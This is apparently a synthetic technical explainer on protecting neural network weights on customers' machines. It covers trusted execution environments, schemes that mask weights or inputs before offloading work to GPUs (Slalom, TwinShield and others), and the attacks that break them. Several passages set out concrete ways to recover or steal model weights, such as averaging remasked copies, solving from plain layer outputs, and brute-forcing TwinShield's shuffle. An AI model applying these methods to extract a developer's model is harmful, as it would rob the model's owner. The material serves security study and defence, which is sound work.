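# Masking neural network weights offloaded to untrusted accelerators with secrets held in secure hardware

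## Protecting secret weights on hardware the owner does not control

A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training, which form the large matrices that multiply the network's inputs. Most of the developer's spending on data, staff and computing time goes into producing them, and anyone with a copy can run the network without the developer. A developer that serves the network over the internet can keep the weights on its own machines and send customers only the answers. But if it installs the network on a customer's laptop, phone or server, to reduce delays or keep the customer's data local, the weights are on a machine whose owner can read its memory.

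Weight masking is one way to protect a model's weights on a customer's machine. The machine receives masked weight matrices, and a small protected part of its processor holds the secrets needed to undo the masking. A fast but unprotected chip, usually a GPU, multiplies by the masked matrices, and the protected part uses the secrets to correct the results. Researchers have published a series of masking schemes since the early 2020s, and other researchers have broken several of them.

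### Linear and nonlinear steps

A neural network is a chain of layers that mostly alternates between linear and nonlinear steps. A linear layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. Convolutions, the filters common in image networks, are also matrix multiplications of this sort. A nonlinear step then applies a simple fixed function to the result. For example, ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The data passed between layers while the network runs are called activations.

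*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the operations in a transformer, the design behind current language models, by whether they contain weights and whether they account for most of the computation. The linear layers do both. The products inside the attention mechanism, which multiply activations by other activations, contain no weights but take a lot of computation on long texts. The remaining operations, such as normalisation and the activation functions, take little computation.

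Linear layers need far more computation than functions like ReLU. With a 768 × 768 weight matrix, the size in the language model BERT-Base, and a text of 768 tokens (words or pieces of words), a linear layer needs 768³ multiplications, about 453 million. ReLU then processes 768² numbers, about 590,000. The linear layers hold the secret weights and also need most of the computation, so a developer cannot simply keep them in the secure hardware and offload the rest.

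### What a trusted execution environment offers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing its code and memory. The TEEs most often named in papers on masking are Intel SGX, which sets aside a protected region inside an ordinary program, and Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal and a secure side. Many TEEs also support attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on the code it has loaded and a remote developer checks the report before sending any secrets.

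Running the whole network inside secure hardware would protect its weights, but it is slow. SGX's protected memory regions have a fixed size, and the processor must keep moving data in and out when a network exceeds it. Newer confidential virtual machines, which protect an entire guest operating system, lift that limit and can hold terabytes, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on confidential language-model serving. They still compute on a CPU, which multiplies matrices far more slowly than a GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that shielding a whole model can slow it by up to 50 times.

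Keeping only some layers inside the TEE reduces the computation done there. Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs, two of which also disguised the layers left outside, against an attacker who could download public models. The attacker's copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made when the TEE held the whole network. With the whole network outside the TEE, they were 4.24 times as accurate, so the partial designs gave little protection. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers dividing the network after training it, when private knowledge has already spread through every layer.

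Their own system, TEESlice, divides the model before training instead of after. It takes a public network as a fixed backbone, trains small private slices alongside it, and keeps only the slices in the TEE. They report the same protection as shielding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier partial designs. But the developer has to build the model that way from the start. Someone who already has a finished model, with private knowledge in every matrix, needs a way to mask all of those matrices before sending them to the accelerator.

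### One layer of split inference

Before the first run, the TEE generates secret random numbers, uses them to turn W into a masked matrix W′, and copies W′ to the accelerator. The accelerator is the untrusted chip that does the heavy arithmetic, such as a GPU, a phone's neural processor or an ordinary CPU. Each linear layer then runs as follows.

1. The TEE sends the input X to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator computes XW′ and returns it.
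3. The TEE unmasks: it uses its secrets to turn XW′ into the true product XW.
4. The TEE applies the nonlinear step, and the outcome becomes the input to the next layer.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let X be the single row (1, 1), so that XW is (4, 6). The TEE picks the secrets 2 and 5 and multiplies the first column of W by 2 and the second by 5. The accelerator holds the rows (2, 10) and (6, 20) and returns (8, 30). The TEE divides these entries by 2 and 5 to recover (4, 6) exactly. This mask is weak because anyone reading the accelerator's memory can still tell that the lower entry of the first column is three times the upper, but every scheme follows the same cycle of masking, multiplying on the accelerator and unmasking.

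The third step must take the TEE much less computation than the original multiplication, or there would be no reason to use the accelerator. In the BERT-sized layer above, undoing a column scaling takes about 590,000 divisions, while the accelerator performs 453 million multiplications. This requirement rules out most of the masks that a cryptographer would try first.

Whether a scheme also masks X depends on whom it protects. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to Slalom. Slalom masked the activations and checked the GPU's results, but it did not stop anyone from stealing the model. Most schemes for protecting weights instead mask W, and many of them give the accelerator X unmasked.

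### What the attacker can do

The attacker owns the device, which makes this a harsher setting than most computer security. He can read all the accelerator's memory and all traffic between it and the TEE. If the TEE replaces its masks from time to time, he can store every version of W′ and compare them. He can run the network on inputs he chooses and see its final outputs. He also knows how the scheme works, and only the random numbers inside the TEE are secret from him.

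Papers usually assume two limits on an attacker who trains a copy of the network. First, the attacker sees only limited answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the network returns only a label ("cat", "positive") and not probabilities, which would give the attacker much more information per query. They checked 24 popular Android apps, three for each of eight common tasks, and all of them returned only labels. The assumption fits classifiers better than chatbots, which return whole paragraphs. Second, the attacker has few labelled examples, typically less than 1% of the number in the original training set.

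The attacker usually also has the public base model, which matters more than the queries. Few developers train from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune an openly available model on private data to get the private one, which the literature calls the victim model. The attacker can identify the base model with known fingerprinting techniques and download it. Because fine-tuning tends to change the weights only a little, the base model's weights closely approximate the matrices that the masks are meant to hide. Liu and colleagues built an attack that uses only the public base model and the masked weights, with no queries.

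Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both study an honest-but-curious attacker, who only records while the accelerator does every multiplication correctly. Nothing on a customer's machine enforces this. The owner can make the accelerator return a wrong product, and a TEE that unmasks it without checking will carry the error into the nonlinear step and later layers, where the owner can observe its effects. Attacks that only require recording still work for an owner who can also tamper, but defences against recording alone may fail, so some schemes have the TEE check the products it gets back.

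### What counts as a successful theft

The strictest measure of a weight-stealing attack is whether it recovers every weight exactly. Liu and colleagues call exact recovery unnecessary. A thief wants a model that works. A looser measure is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the victim give the same answer. Agreement counts shared mistakes as well as shared correct answers, so it measures how closely the copy matches the victim and not just how accurate the copy is. Against ArrowCloak, a recent masking scheme, Liu and colleagues rebuilt three classifiers that agreed with their victims on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

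The most common measure is the accuracy of the surrogate model, meaning the attacker's copy, on the victim's own task. Interpreting that accuracy requires two reference points. The first is the accuracy the attacker gets with the unmasked weights (white-box access). The second is the black-box baseline, which is the accuracy the attacker gets from the public base model and a few labelled examples, without using the exposed weights. The attacker could reach this baseline even if the TEE held the entire network, so no mask can push surrogate accuracy below it. Zhou and colleagues measured both reference points on ten pairings of model and task, four of which appear here with the average of all ten.

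| Model and task | Random guessing | Black-box baseline | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33% | 45.80% | 84.67% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 50% | 58.20% | 93.16% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 (sort small pictures into 100 classes) | 1% | 68.44% | 90.44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 33% | 72.36% | 91.41% |
| Average of all ten pairings | – | 62.51% | 91.11% |

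Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the surrogate comes within five percentage points of the victim's accuracy. This threshold is a convention. An attack whose surrogate averaged 80% accuracy would count as a failure, even though it would have taken well over half of what the masks were meant to protect.

The baseline also depends on how much data the attacker can label. With one per cent of SST-2, about 670 sentences, the smaller Qwen model in the study reached only 51.17% accuracy, barely above chance. An attacker who labelled more sentences would presumably have a higher baseline and gain less from the exposed weights. For the same reason, a ratio from one study does not transfer to another. The white-box result was 4.24 times the baseline in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 1.46 times in these.

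Very low surrogate accuracy can also be misleading. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned masked weights without first removing the masks, the surrogates averaged about 40% accuracy, worse than if the attacker had discarded the masked weights. A paper that reported only that result would make its defence look better than perfect protection. When the same researchers worked out the structure of the masks and removed them before fine-tuning, the same schemes yielded surrogates at about 90%. Low surrogate accuracy therefore shows only that the attack tried did poorly, and a stronger attack may do much better.

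### Two assumptions behind every scheme

All of this assumes that the TEE itself does not leak. The papers by Zhang, Zhou and Liu and their colleagues each exclude side channels, the physical or timing traces that reveal what a processor is doing. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploited how AMD's SEV, a widely used TEE, always encrypts the same value at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. A host that logs these repeats while a network runs gets a trace that depends on the weights. From the trace of a single run, or of one run per class for tasks with more than two classes, a second neural network generated new weights that performed the victim network's task with 77% to 97% test accuracy. Masking schemes also keep their secrets in a TEE, and if those secrets leak, even a strong mask does not protect the weights.

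The other assumption is that the accelerator has no secure mode of its own. This was true when researchers designed the first of these schemes, but it is now false for a good part of the data-centre market. NVIDIA's recent server GPUs extend the TEE to the accelerator by isolating its memory for one confidential virtual machine and encrypting the traffic between the two. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how a developer releases a model to such a GPU. NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each chip at manufacture, and a remote service checks the signed reports from the GPU and the CPU against known good values. The developer releases the key that decrypts the model only after this check passes. The GPU then computes on the real weights, so they need no mask.

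The slowdown from confidential computing can be small. NVIDIA's own tests on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters showed throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found losses of 1% to 3% on a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with the inference software's default settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, so neither set of figures is independent.

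By late 2026 customers could rent such machines as well as buy them. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran its tests on one in the cloud and cites Google Cloud's documentation for the machine type. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) reported AMD's November announcement that its processors host Google's TPU 8tx, the first cloud system to bring hardware-enforced confidential computing to Google's own AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* noted that key security details remained unpublished and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs, according to Verdict's *Nvidia launches Rubin platform with six new chips targeting advanced AI*.

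These are all data-centre products. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, its list of hardware for confidential containers, includes only the H100, H200, B200 and server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 as GPUs, and no consumer graphics cards. Liu and colleagues likewise describe mature support as largely confined to recent NVIDIA server chips and missing from much of the hardware in use. A developer whose model runs on a rented or recent server can now use protection that slows it by only a few per cent, and has little reason to accept the risks of masking. Masking remains of interest for older servers and for customers' own computers, where the machine's owner can still inspect what is on the GPU.

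## Hiding inputs from the accelerator with one-time masks

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), on which later masking schemes build, protects the user's data but not the model's weights. Tramèr and Boneh designed it for servers that already have the model, either because the operator owns it or because it is public. A user sends a photograph or a medical record over an encrypted channel to a TEE on such a server. The TEE passes the matrix multiplications to a GPU in the same machine, but first masks the data so that the operator cannot read it from the GPU's memory.

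Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, could also hide the inputs. Tramèr and Boneh rejected it because it would take longer than running the whole network inside the TEE.

### Masking one layer

The method relies on the identity (x + r)W = xW + rW. If the TEE adds a secret random row r to the input x, the accelerator's product differs from xW by rW. A TEE that already has rW can subtract it to recover xW.

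1. Before any input arrives, the TEE draws r, with one random number for each entry of x, and computes u = rW.
2. When x arrives, the TEE sends x + r to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator returns (x + r)W.
4. The TEE subtracts u, which leaves xW.
5. The TEE applies the nonlinear step and begins the next layer with a new r.

All of this arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Slalom first converts each weight and input to a whole number by multiplying it by 2⁸ = 256 and rounding, so 0.731 becomes 187. A product of two such numbers includes the factor 256 twice, so the TEE divides by 256 and rounds again before the next layer.

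The prime must be larger than any true value in the network, because larger values would wrap around and come back wrong. Slalom uses p = 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213. This is just below 2²⁴, and 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. The masked multiplications need 64-bit numbers, which slows the GPU. Rounding slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of photograph classification, from 71.0% to 70.6% for the network VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50.

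For example, take p = 97, let W have the rows (3, 5) and (7, 2), and let x be (4, 6). The product xW is (54, 32). Before x arrives, the TEE draws r = (50, 20) and computes rW. Both entries are 290, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 97, so u = (96, 96). When x arrives, the TEE sends x + r = (54, 26). The accelerator computes 344 and 322 and returns the remainders, (53, 31). The TEE subtracts 96 from each and gets −43 and −65. Adding 97 to both gives (54, 32).

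### Why the mask hides the input completely

An attacker who reads the accelerator's memory finds (54, 26) and also knows W and p, but the input could still be anything. If x was (4, 6), the mask was (50, 20). If x was (0, 0), the mask was (54, 26), and if x was (80, 1), the mask was (71, 25). Each of the 97² = 9,409 possible inputs matches exactly one mask, and the TEE was equally likely to draw any of them, so seeing the masked input makes no input more likely than it was before. The returned product does not help either, because the attacker could have computed it from W and (54, 26). Cryptographers call this kind of masking a one-time pad.

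The TEE can safely use each pad only once. If it used (50, 20) again for the input (5, 6), it would send (55, 26). An attacker who subtracted the earlier masked input from this one would learn that the first entry had risen by one and the second had not changed.

In Slalom, the TEE generates pseudorandom masks from a short secret seed with a standard cipher, so it can recreate r when needed instead of storing it. The proof that the input stays hidden therefore assumes that nobody can tell the cipher's output from true randomness.

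### Why noise on ordinary decimals leaks

Adding noise directly to a network's usual floating-point numbers would give the attacker information, although it would avoid the rounding and the prime. No distribution is uniform over the whole real line, so the noise must either stay within some range or cluster around some centre, and both reveal something about the hidden values.

Suppose an activation lies between −1 and 1, and the TEE adds noise drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. If the attacker sees 4.2, he learns nothing, because every possible activation is equally likely to have produced it. If he sees 10.7, he knows that the activation was at least 0.7. One masked value in ten falls below −9 or above 9, where it rules out some activations. Arithmetic modulo p has no such edges, because numbers that pass the top wrap around to the bottom. *Secure multiparty computations in floating-point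 arithmetic* (2020) proves limits on how many bits leak through uniform noise of this kind.

For noise with a normal distribution, *Secure PAC Bayesian Regression via Real Shamir Secret Sharing* (2021) gives the bound

I(x; x − r) ≤ ½ log(1 + σₓ²/σᵣ²).

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the masked value reveals about the true one. The right side contains the variances of the data and the noise. If the noise has 100 times the standard deviation of the data, the bound is about 0.00007 bits per number. More noise lowers the bound but never brings it to zero, and the leaks add up. One run of VGG16 sends about 9.1 million masked numbers, and their bounds total about 650 bits.

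More noise also reduces precision. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so adding noise a million times larger than an activation destroys nearly all of the activation's digits, and subtracting the noise does not restore them. Schemes that use real-valued noise therefore allow a limited leak. *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which covers matrix products split among several machines, calculates the noise variance needed to keep the leak under a chosen level. Such a calculation requires a limit on the size of the data, because a number of unlimited size can carry any amount of information through the noise.

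### What Slalom gained, and the work it moved

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor, which supports SGX, and an NVIDIA TITAN XP graphics card. The baseline ran the whole network in the SGX enclave, the protected region of memory. VGG16 ran 13.0 times as fast with masked inputs, and 10.7 times as fast when the TEE also tested each returned product with Freivalds' check, a fast randomised test. MobileNet, a network for phones, does little computation per layer, so the TEE has less to offload. A MobileNet variant with fewer nonlinear steps ran 5.0 times as fast with masks alone and 4.1 times as fast with masks and checks.

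With masks and checks, ResNets of 18 to 152 layers ran at 4.4 to 9.0 times the throughput of the TEE alone. The code performed every step in these runs but did not use correctly computed values of u, so the figures measure speed and do not come from a working private system. Across all the tests, the paper's headline result is a gain of 4 to 11 times.

Some of the gain on VGG16 comes from SGX's small memory. Processors of the time reserved only 128 MB for protected memory, and VGG16's weights take about 550 MB. On the same processor outside SGX, the gain fell from 10.7 to 8.1 times. The unprotected GPU was far faster than Slalom, at more than 50 times the enclave's speed. The GPU took at most a tenth of Slalom's running time, and the enclave spent the rest masking, unmasking and checking.

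These speeds exclude the time spent preparing the masks. Computing u = rW takes as many multiplications as computing xW. The TEE has to do it alone, because if it gave r to the GPU, the operator could subtract r from x + r and read the input. Nonlinear steps make up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, so preparing the masks for one image takes nearly as long as running that image in the enclave. If the enclave alone takes one second per image, preparing masks for 1,000 images takes about 1,000 seconds, and processing the images afterwards takes about 93 seconds. The method doesn't help a TEE that is busy all the time, so Tramèr and Boneh propose it for data that arrive at irregular intervals and then need fast processing.

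The prepared values also need storage. VGG16 needs 13.6 million of them per image, one for each output of its linear layers. At three bytes each, that is about 41 MB per image, or 41 GB for 1,000 images. Slalom stores them encrypted in ordinary memory or on disk. Later systems saved this work by building their masks from a small stored set, but Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke this shortcut in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. The values can't be prepared in advance for training, because the weights change after every batch of examples, which makes the stored values of u useless.

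Slalom also moves a lot of data, because the TEE and the GPU exchange masked inputs and products at every linear layer. For VGG16, this comes to more than 50 MB per image. Tramèr and Boneh accept this only because both processors are in the same machine.

### The weights stay visible

The GPU holds the weights W in the clear throughout, and Tramèr and Boneh write that Slalom does not try to hide them from it. Their claim of model privacy applies only to the customer, who learns nothing about the model beyond what the answers reveal.

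Slalom therefore can't keep a developer's model private on a customer's computer, because the customer could copy the weights from the GPU's memory.

Input masks are also useful in systems that hide the weights. Saini and colleagues list ShadowNet, SLIP and TransLinkGuard as systems that change the weights and also add a one-time mask to the activations. In TransLinkGuard, the accelerator holds the weights in a secret order, and the TEE must reorder the activations to match before sending them. An attacker who saw the same activations before and after reordering could work out the order, so the TEE adds a mask first.

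### Attention multiplies two changing matrices

In the image networks that Tramèr and Boneh tested, every large multiplication involves a fixed W, so the TEE can prepare rW in advance. Transformers also multiply activations by other activations. For a text of N tokens, three weight matrices turn the input X into the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. The attention step then computes QKᵀ, where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The result is an N × N table of scores for how much each token should draw on each of the others. The network applies softmax to each row and multiplies the result by V.

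Slalom's method works for Q = XW_Q, because W_Q is fixed, but not for QKᵀ. If the TEE masks both matrices, the accelerator computes

(Q + R_Q)(Kᵀ + R_Kᵀ) = QKᵀ + R_Q Kᵀ + Q R_Kᵀ + R_Q R_Kᵀ.

The TEE can prepare R_Q R_Kᵀ in advance, but R_Q Kᵀ and Q R_Kᵀ depend on the input. Computing either of them in the TEE takes as much work as computing QKᵀ there.

In *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that transformers ran only about 1.5 times as fast with their weight layers offloaded as in the TEE alone. Attention products and softmax stayed in the TEE and still took more than 60% of the running time. Their system, TwinShield, offloads those operations too.

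For the attention product, the accelerator also computes the missing terms. The TEE appends rows containing aR_Q to the masked Q and columns containing bR_Kᵀ to the masked Kᵀ, where a and b are secret numbers. It then shuffles the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second and sends both to the accelerator.

The recovery is easiest to follow with single numbers modulo 97. Let Q be 4 and K be 6, so that the answer is 24, and let the masks be 50 and 20. With a = 6 and b = 4, the TEE sends 54 and 9 for Q (9 is what remains of 6 × 50) and 26 and 80 for K. The accelerator returns all four products:

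- 54 × 26 leaves 46, the masked answer.
- 54 × 80 leaves 52. Dividing out b gives 13, which is 54 × 20.
- 9 × 26 leaves 40. Dividing out a gives 39, which is 50 × 26.
- 9 × 80 leaves 41. Dividing out both gives 30, which is 50 × 20.

The TEE subtracts 13 and 39 from 46. Doing so subtracts 50 × 20 one time too many, so the TEE adds 30 back and gets 24. The accelerator does four times as many multiplications as the plain product needs, and the TEE does only additions and multiplications by single numbers.

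This method's security is much less certain than that of Slalom's mask, because the accelerator receives the masks themselves, disguised only by the factors a and b and by the shuffling. Xue and colleagues argue that masked rows and scaled masks both look random, so an attacker would have to guess the whole order. They put the difficulty at 13,471 bits for 128 rows and an 8-bit factor, but their formula gives about 1,692 bits, which would still be far too many to guess.

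But the attacker can test two rows at a time instead of guessing the whole order. He multiplies one row by a trial factor and subtracts it from the other. If he has picked a masked row, its own mask and the right factor, the result is a row of Q. He would recognise it because its entries must be small compared with p to keep the sums in QKᵀ from wrapping around, while a wrong choice gives numbers scattered over the whole range. With 256 rows and an 8-bit factor, there are only about 17 million combinations to try. Xue and colleagues suggest strengthening the protocol by using a different factor for each row, but this leaves the number of combinations unchanged. The protocol as they describe it therefore appears open to an attack that an ordinary computer could carry out.

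For softmax, TwinShield offloads the exponentials, which take most of the time. The TEE computes eʳ in advance and sends x − r to the accelerator, which returns e^(x−r). The TEE multiplies this by eʳ to get eˣ, then does the remaining additions and divisions. Xue and colleagues describe r as a random element of the finite field, but the identity fails when x − r wraps around the prime. Exponentials of numbers drawn from the whole field would also be too large for a computer to represent. In practice r must come from a limited range, so x − r reveals a little about x when it falls near the ends of its own range, as also happens when noise masks ordinary decimals.

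Xue and colleagues ran TwinShield on an Intel Xeon server with SGX and an NVIDIA A40 GPU. These are their times in seconds for one inference, with masking and with checks on the results.

| Model | Everything in the TEE | Only weight layers offloaded | TwinShield | TwinShield's gain over the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (images) | 0.713 | 0.523 | 0.188 | 3.8 times |
| BERT-Base (text) | 1.294 | 0.886 | 0.216 | 6.0 times |
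| CLIP (images and text) | 1.972 | 1.298 | 0.363 | 5.4 times |
| LLaMA-7B (text) | 113.4 | 75.28 | 18.60 | 6.1 times |

The gain grew with input length, from 2.8 times at 64 tokens to 10.7 times at 256. Rounding to whole numbers lowered accuracy by up to 1.9%, although the paper's conclusion claims no loss. Preparation again took much of the TEE's time. For one softmax at 256 tokens, the TEE spent 5.8 milliseconds before the input arrived and 1.2 milliseconds after.

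TwinShield, like Slalom, gives the accelerator the weights unmasked. Xue and colleagues place TwinShield among schemes that assume the same party owns the model and runs the server. *SpliTEE* (2026) makes the same assumption. It applies Slalom's split to language models and adds differential privacy, a formal limit on how much an observer can learn about any one input. Its measurements show that offloading still matters with newer TEEs. For up to 800 generated tokens, a GPU was 10 to 27 times as fast as Intel TDX, Intel's version of a confidential virtual machine.

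All these methods need frequent exchanges between the TEE and the GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) reduces this traffic by having the GPU run a chain of linear and nonlinear steps and return only selected results for checking. It leaves open how to hide inputs or weights in such a chain, because the TEE would have to undo the masks after several steps at once instead of after a single multiplication.

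## Why weights are harder to hide than inputs

Slalom hides an input by adding random numbers to it. The TEE could likewise add a random matrix R, with entries drawn uniformly modulo p, to the weights W and give W + R to the accelerator. This would hide W as completely as Slalom's masks hide an input, but the TEE would then have to remove the effect of R from the result, which takes too much work.

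### Why a random weight mask saves no work

The difference comes from what the TEE knows before an input arrives.

1. An input mask r adds rW to the product. The TEE knows r and W in advance, so it can compute rW while it is idle.
2. A weight mask R adds XR to the product. The TEE knows R in advance but not X, which depends on the user's input and on every earlier layer.
3. The TEE therefore has to compute XR during the inference. R has the same shape as W and no pattern to exploit, so XR takes as many multiplications as XW.
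4. A TEE with time to compute XR could have computed XW instead and left the accelerator out.

Zhou and colleagues call such a mask "self-defeating". The TEE can't simply pass the extra product to the accelerator either, because an attacker who sees R can subtract it from W + R. (ShadowNet, a system for image networks on users' devices, does pass this work to the accelerator, but with the mask in disguise.)

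Masking the input as well doesn't help. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, describe the case where both are masked. For one input row x, the accelerator returns (x + r)(W + R), and the TEE must subtract rW and (x + r)R to get xW. The TEE can compute rW in advance, but it can't compute (x + r)R until it has x.

Multiplying W by a dense secret matrix T has the same problem. The accelerator returns XWT, and the TEE has to multiply this by the inverse of T, which is another full matrix product.

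For the BERT-sized layer and a text of 768 tokens, multiplying X by a dense mask R takes the TEE about 453 million multiplications, as many as multiplying X by W. A mask of rank 2 reduces this to about 2.4 million, or 1/192 as many. In that case, R is the product ABᵀ of two matrices with 768 rows and two columns each. The TEE multiplies X by A and then the result by Bᵀ, and each step takes 768 × 768 × 2 multiplications.

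Zhou and colleagues timed several kinds of unmasking on a layer and text of this size. Their TEE code ran in Python inside an SGX enclave.

| What the TEE removes | Multiplications or divisions | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Column scaling | 0.59 million | 0.87 ms |
| Column reordering | none | 4.12 ms |
| Low-rank mask, rank 1 | 1.2 million | 3.05 ms |
| Low-rank mask, rank 2 | 2.4 million | 5.93 ms |
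| Low-rank mask, rank 4 | 4.7 million | 9.51 ms |
| Dense random mask | 453 million | not timed |

Undoing a reordering takes no arithmetic, but the TEE has to move 590,000 numbers in memory, which took longer than the divisions for column scaling.

The GPU's multiplication took only about 0.26 milliseconds, and removing a rank-2 mask from the product took 23 times as long. For a whole BERT block under ArrowCloak, GPU computation took 6 of the 923 milliseconds. Unmasking took 461, transfers between the TEE and the GPU took 390, and preparing the masks took most of the rest. The prototype sent its data through sockets, a slow method that better engineering could speed up. These masks save time only if the TEE would take longer to compute XW by itself, and the timing tests do not include that computation.

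### What makes a weight mask usable

Zhou and colleagues define a usable mask as a pair of operations. The TEE applies one to W before the matrix leaves, and the other to the product that comes back. The pair must meet three conditions:

- It is correct: unmasking gives XW for every possible X.
- It is cheap: masking and unmasking together cost far less than computing XW.
- It resists extraction: an attacker who sees the masked weights can't use them to build a surrogate about as accurate as the victim.

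A dense random mask on the weight matrix W gives correct results and makes the weights hard to extract, but it takes a lot of computation. Leaving W unmasked avoids that computation and still gives correct results, but doesn't protect the weights.

Zhou and colleagues state the last condition as a game. The attacker records up to T masked versions of the weights, along with the input and returned product for every offloaded layer, and has up to B labelled examples. He may choose each query after seeing the earlier results and may use any polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. He wins if his surrogate model's accuracy is within five points of the victim's.

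A mask's resistance depends on T and B. Resistance is the only one of the three conditions that testing can't establish. Algebra can prove correctness, and counting operations shows how much computation the mask requires, but failed attacks don't prove that a mask is resistant.

Developers can apply several masks one after another and undo them in reverse order. Zhou and colleagues prove that the total overhead is the sum of each mask's overhead and that, under certain conditions, the combination is at least as hard to extract as the strongest mask in it. It may be no harder, so combining weak masks does not guarantee a strong one.

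The cost condition rules out a mask made of unrelated random numbers. Liu and colleagues observe that lightweight schemes therefore use scaling, reordering and structured masks instead of dense secret transformations. All of these rely on very few secrets. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-2 mask uses 3,072 secret numbers to hide 589,824 weights, and column scaling uses 768.

A short secret can produce safe masks. Slalom generates its input masks from a short seed, using a cipher whose output shows no pattern. But a weight mask R needs a pattern for the TEE to compute XR quickly, and an attacker may be able to find that pattern.

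### Every query uses the same weights

The TEE sends each activation to the accelerator once, under a mask it never reuses. The weights stay the same, so a small leak that would be tolerable for one input can add up over many queries and reveal the whole weight matrix.

Replacing the mask regularly can weaken the protection. Suppose the TEE adds a new random number to the same weight each time, and these numbers average zero and have a typical size of 1. One masked copy reveals little about the weight, but the average of 10,000 copies is typically within 0.01 of it. Uniform masks modulo p would not average out, but dense ones require too much computation. Zhou and colleagues found that comparing differently masked copies can make the weights easier to recover.

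### Recovering weights from plain inputs and outputs

An attacker who sees a layer's true inputs and outputs can also recover its weights without using the masked matrix. For example, if the weight matrix W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the input (1, 1) gives (4, 6) and the input (1, 2) gives (7, 10). Subtracting the first output from the second gives (3, 4), the second row of W, and subtracting that from (4, 6) gives the first row.

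The same method works at any size. If X has as many independent rows as W has rows, X has an inverse and W = X⁻¹Y, where Y is the output. For the BERT-sized layer, 768 independent rows are enough, and a few short texts could supply them. Rounding makes the answer slightly inexact, but the attacker can reduce this error by collecting more rows and fitting W to all of them.

An attacker who controls the layer's input directly can read W without solving equations, because an input row with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere returns one row of W. Typing text into a model doesn't usually give that much control over its inner layers, but the device's owner can also alter what the accelerator sends back. Saini and colleagues used such inputs, along with all-zero inputs, to recover a secret reordering of the weights in a simulated TransLinkGuard-style system.

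The TEE must therefore keep XW secret, but this may not be enough, because the accelerator needs the output of the nonlinear step as input to the next layer. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so each positive output the attacker sees is an exact entry of XW and gives one equation about one column of W. With a bias (a constant that many layers add to each column), a BERT-sized column has 769 unknowns. If half the outputs are positive, about 1,540 tokens give the attacker enough equations for every column. If only one in ten is positive, the attacker needs about 7,700 tokens.

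BERT uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and each positive output of GELU also comes from exactly one input. In BERT's feed-forward block, GELU's output is the input to the next weight matrix. If the accelerator receives the inputs to both matrices unmasked, even a perfect mask on the first matrix fails to protect it. The nonlinear step hides more elsewhere in the network, for example where normalisation rescales every row by a number the attacker doesn't see.

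*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes the same exposure in a system meant to protect genetic data.

In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, the client encrypts its data, and another party's computer does the matrix multiplications on the encrypted numbers. The client decrypts the activations at every nonlinear step, so it sees all of them. The paper therefore does not claim to keep the model confidential, and acknowledges that a determined client could extract the weights.

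### A public base model leaves little to hide

A one-time pad protects a message even from an attacker who already knows most of it, but a structured mask doesn't, because the attacker can use what they know to find the structure.

Suppose the developer fine-tuned a public matrix with rows (1.1, 1.9) and (2.9, 4.1) into a private one with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The TEE adds a rank-1 mask with rows (10, 15) and (14, 21), in which the second column is 1.5 times the first. The accelerator holds the masked matrix, with rows (11, 17) and (17, 25). The attacker subtracts the public matrix and gets (9.9, 15.1) and (14.1, 20.9). The second column is now 1.53 times the first in one row and 1.48 times in the other, which reveals the mask's ratio of about 1.5. In a real layer, the attacker could check this pattern across hundreds of rows.

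The attacker can also use the public model to test a guess at the mask. Removing the right mask leaves a matrix that resembles the public one, which usually doesn't happen with a wrong mask.

A developer who trains a model from scratch and publishes no earlier version avoids this problem but not the others. Saini and colleagues point out that most attacks on such systems need a known public model, while their attack does not.

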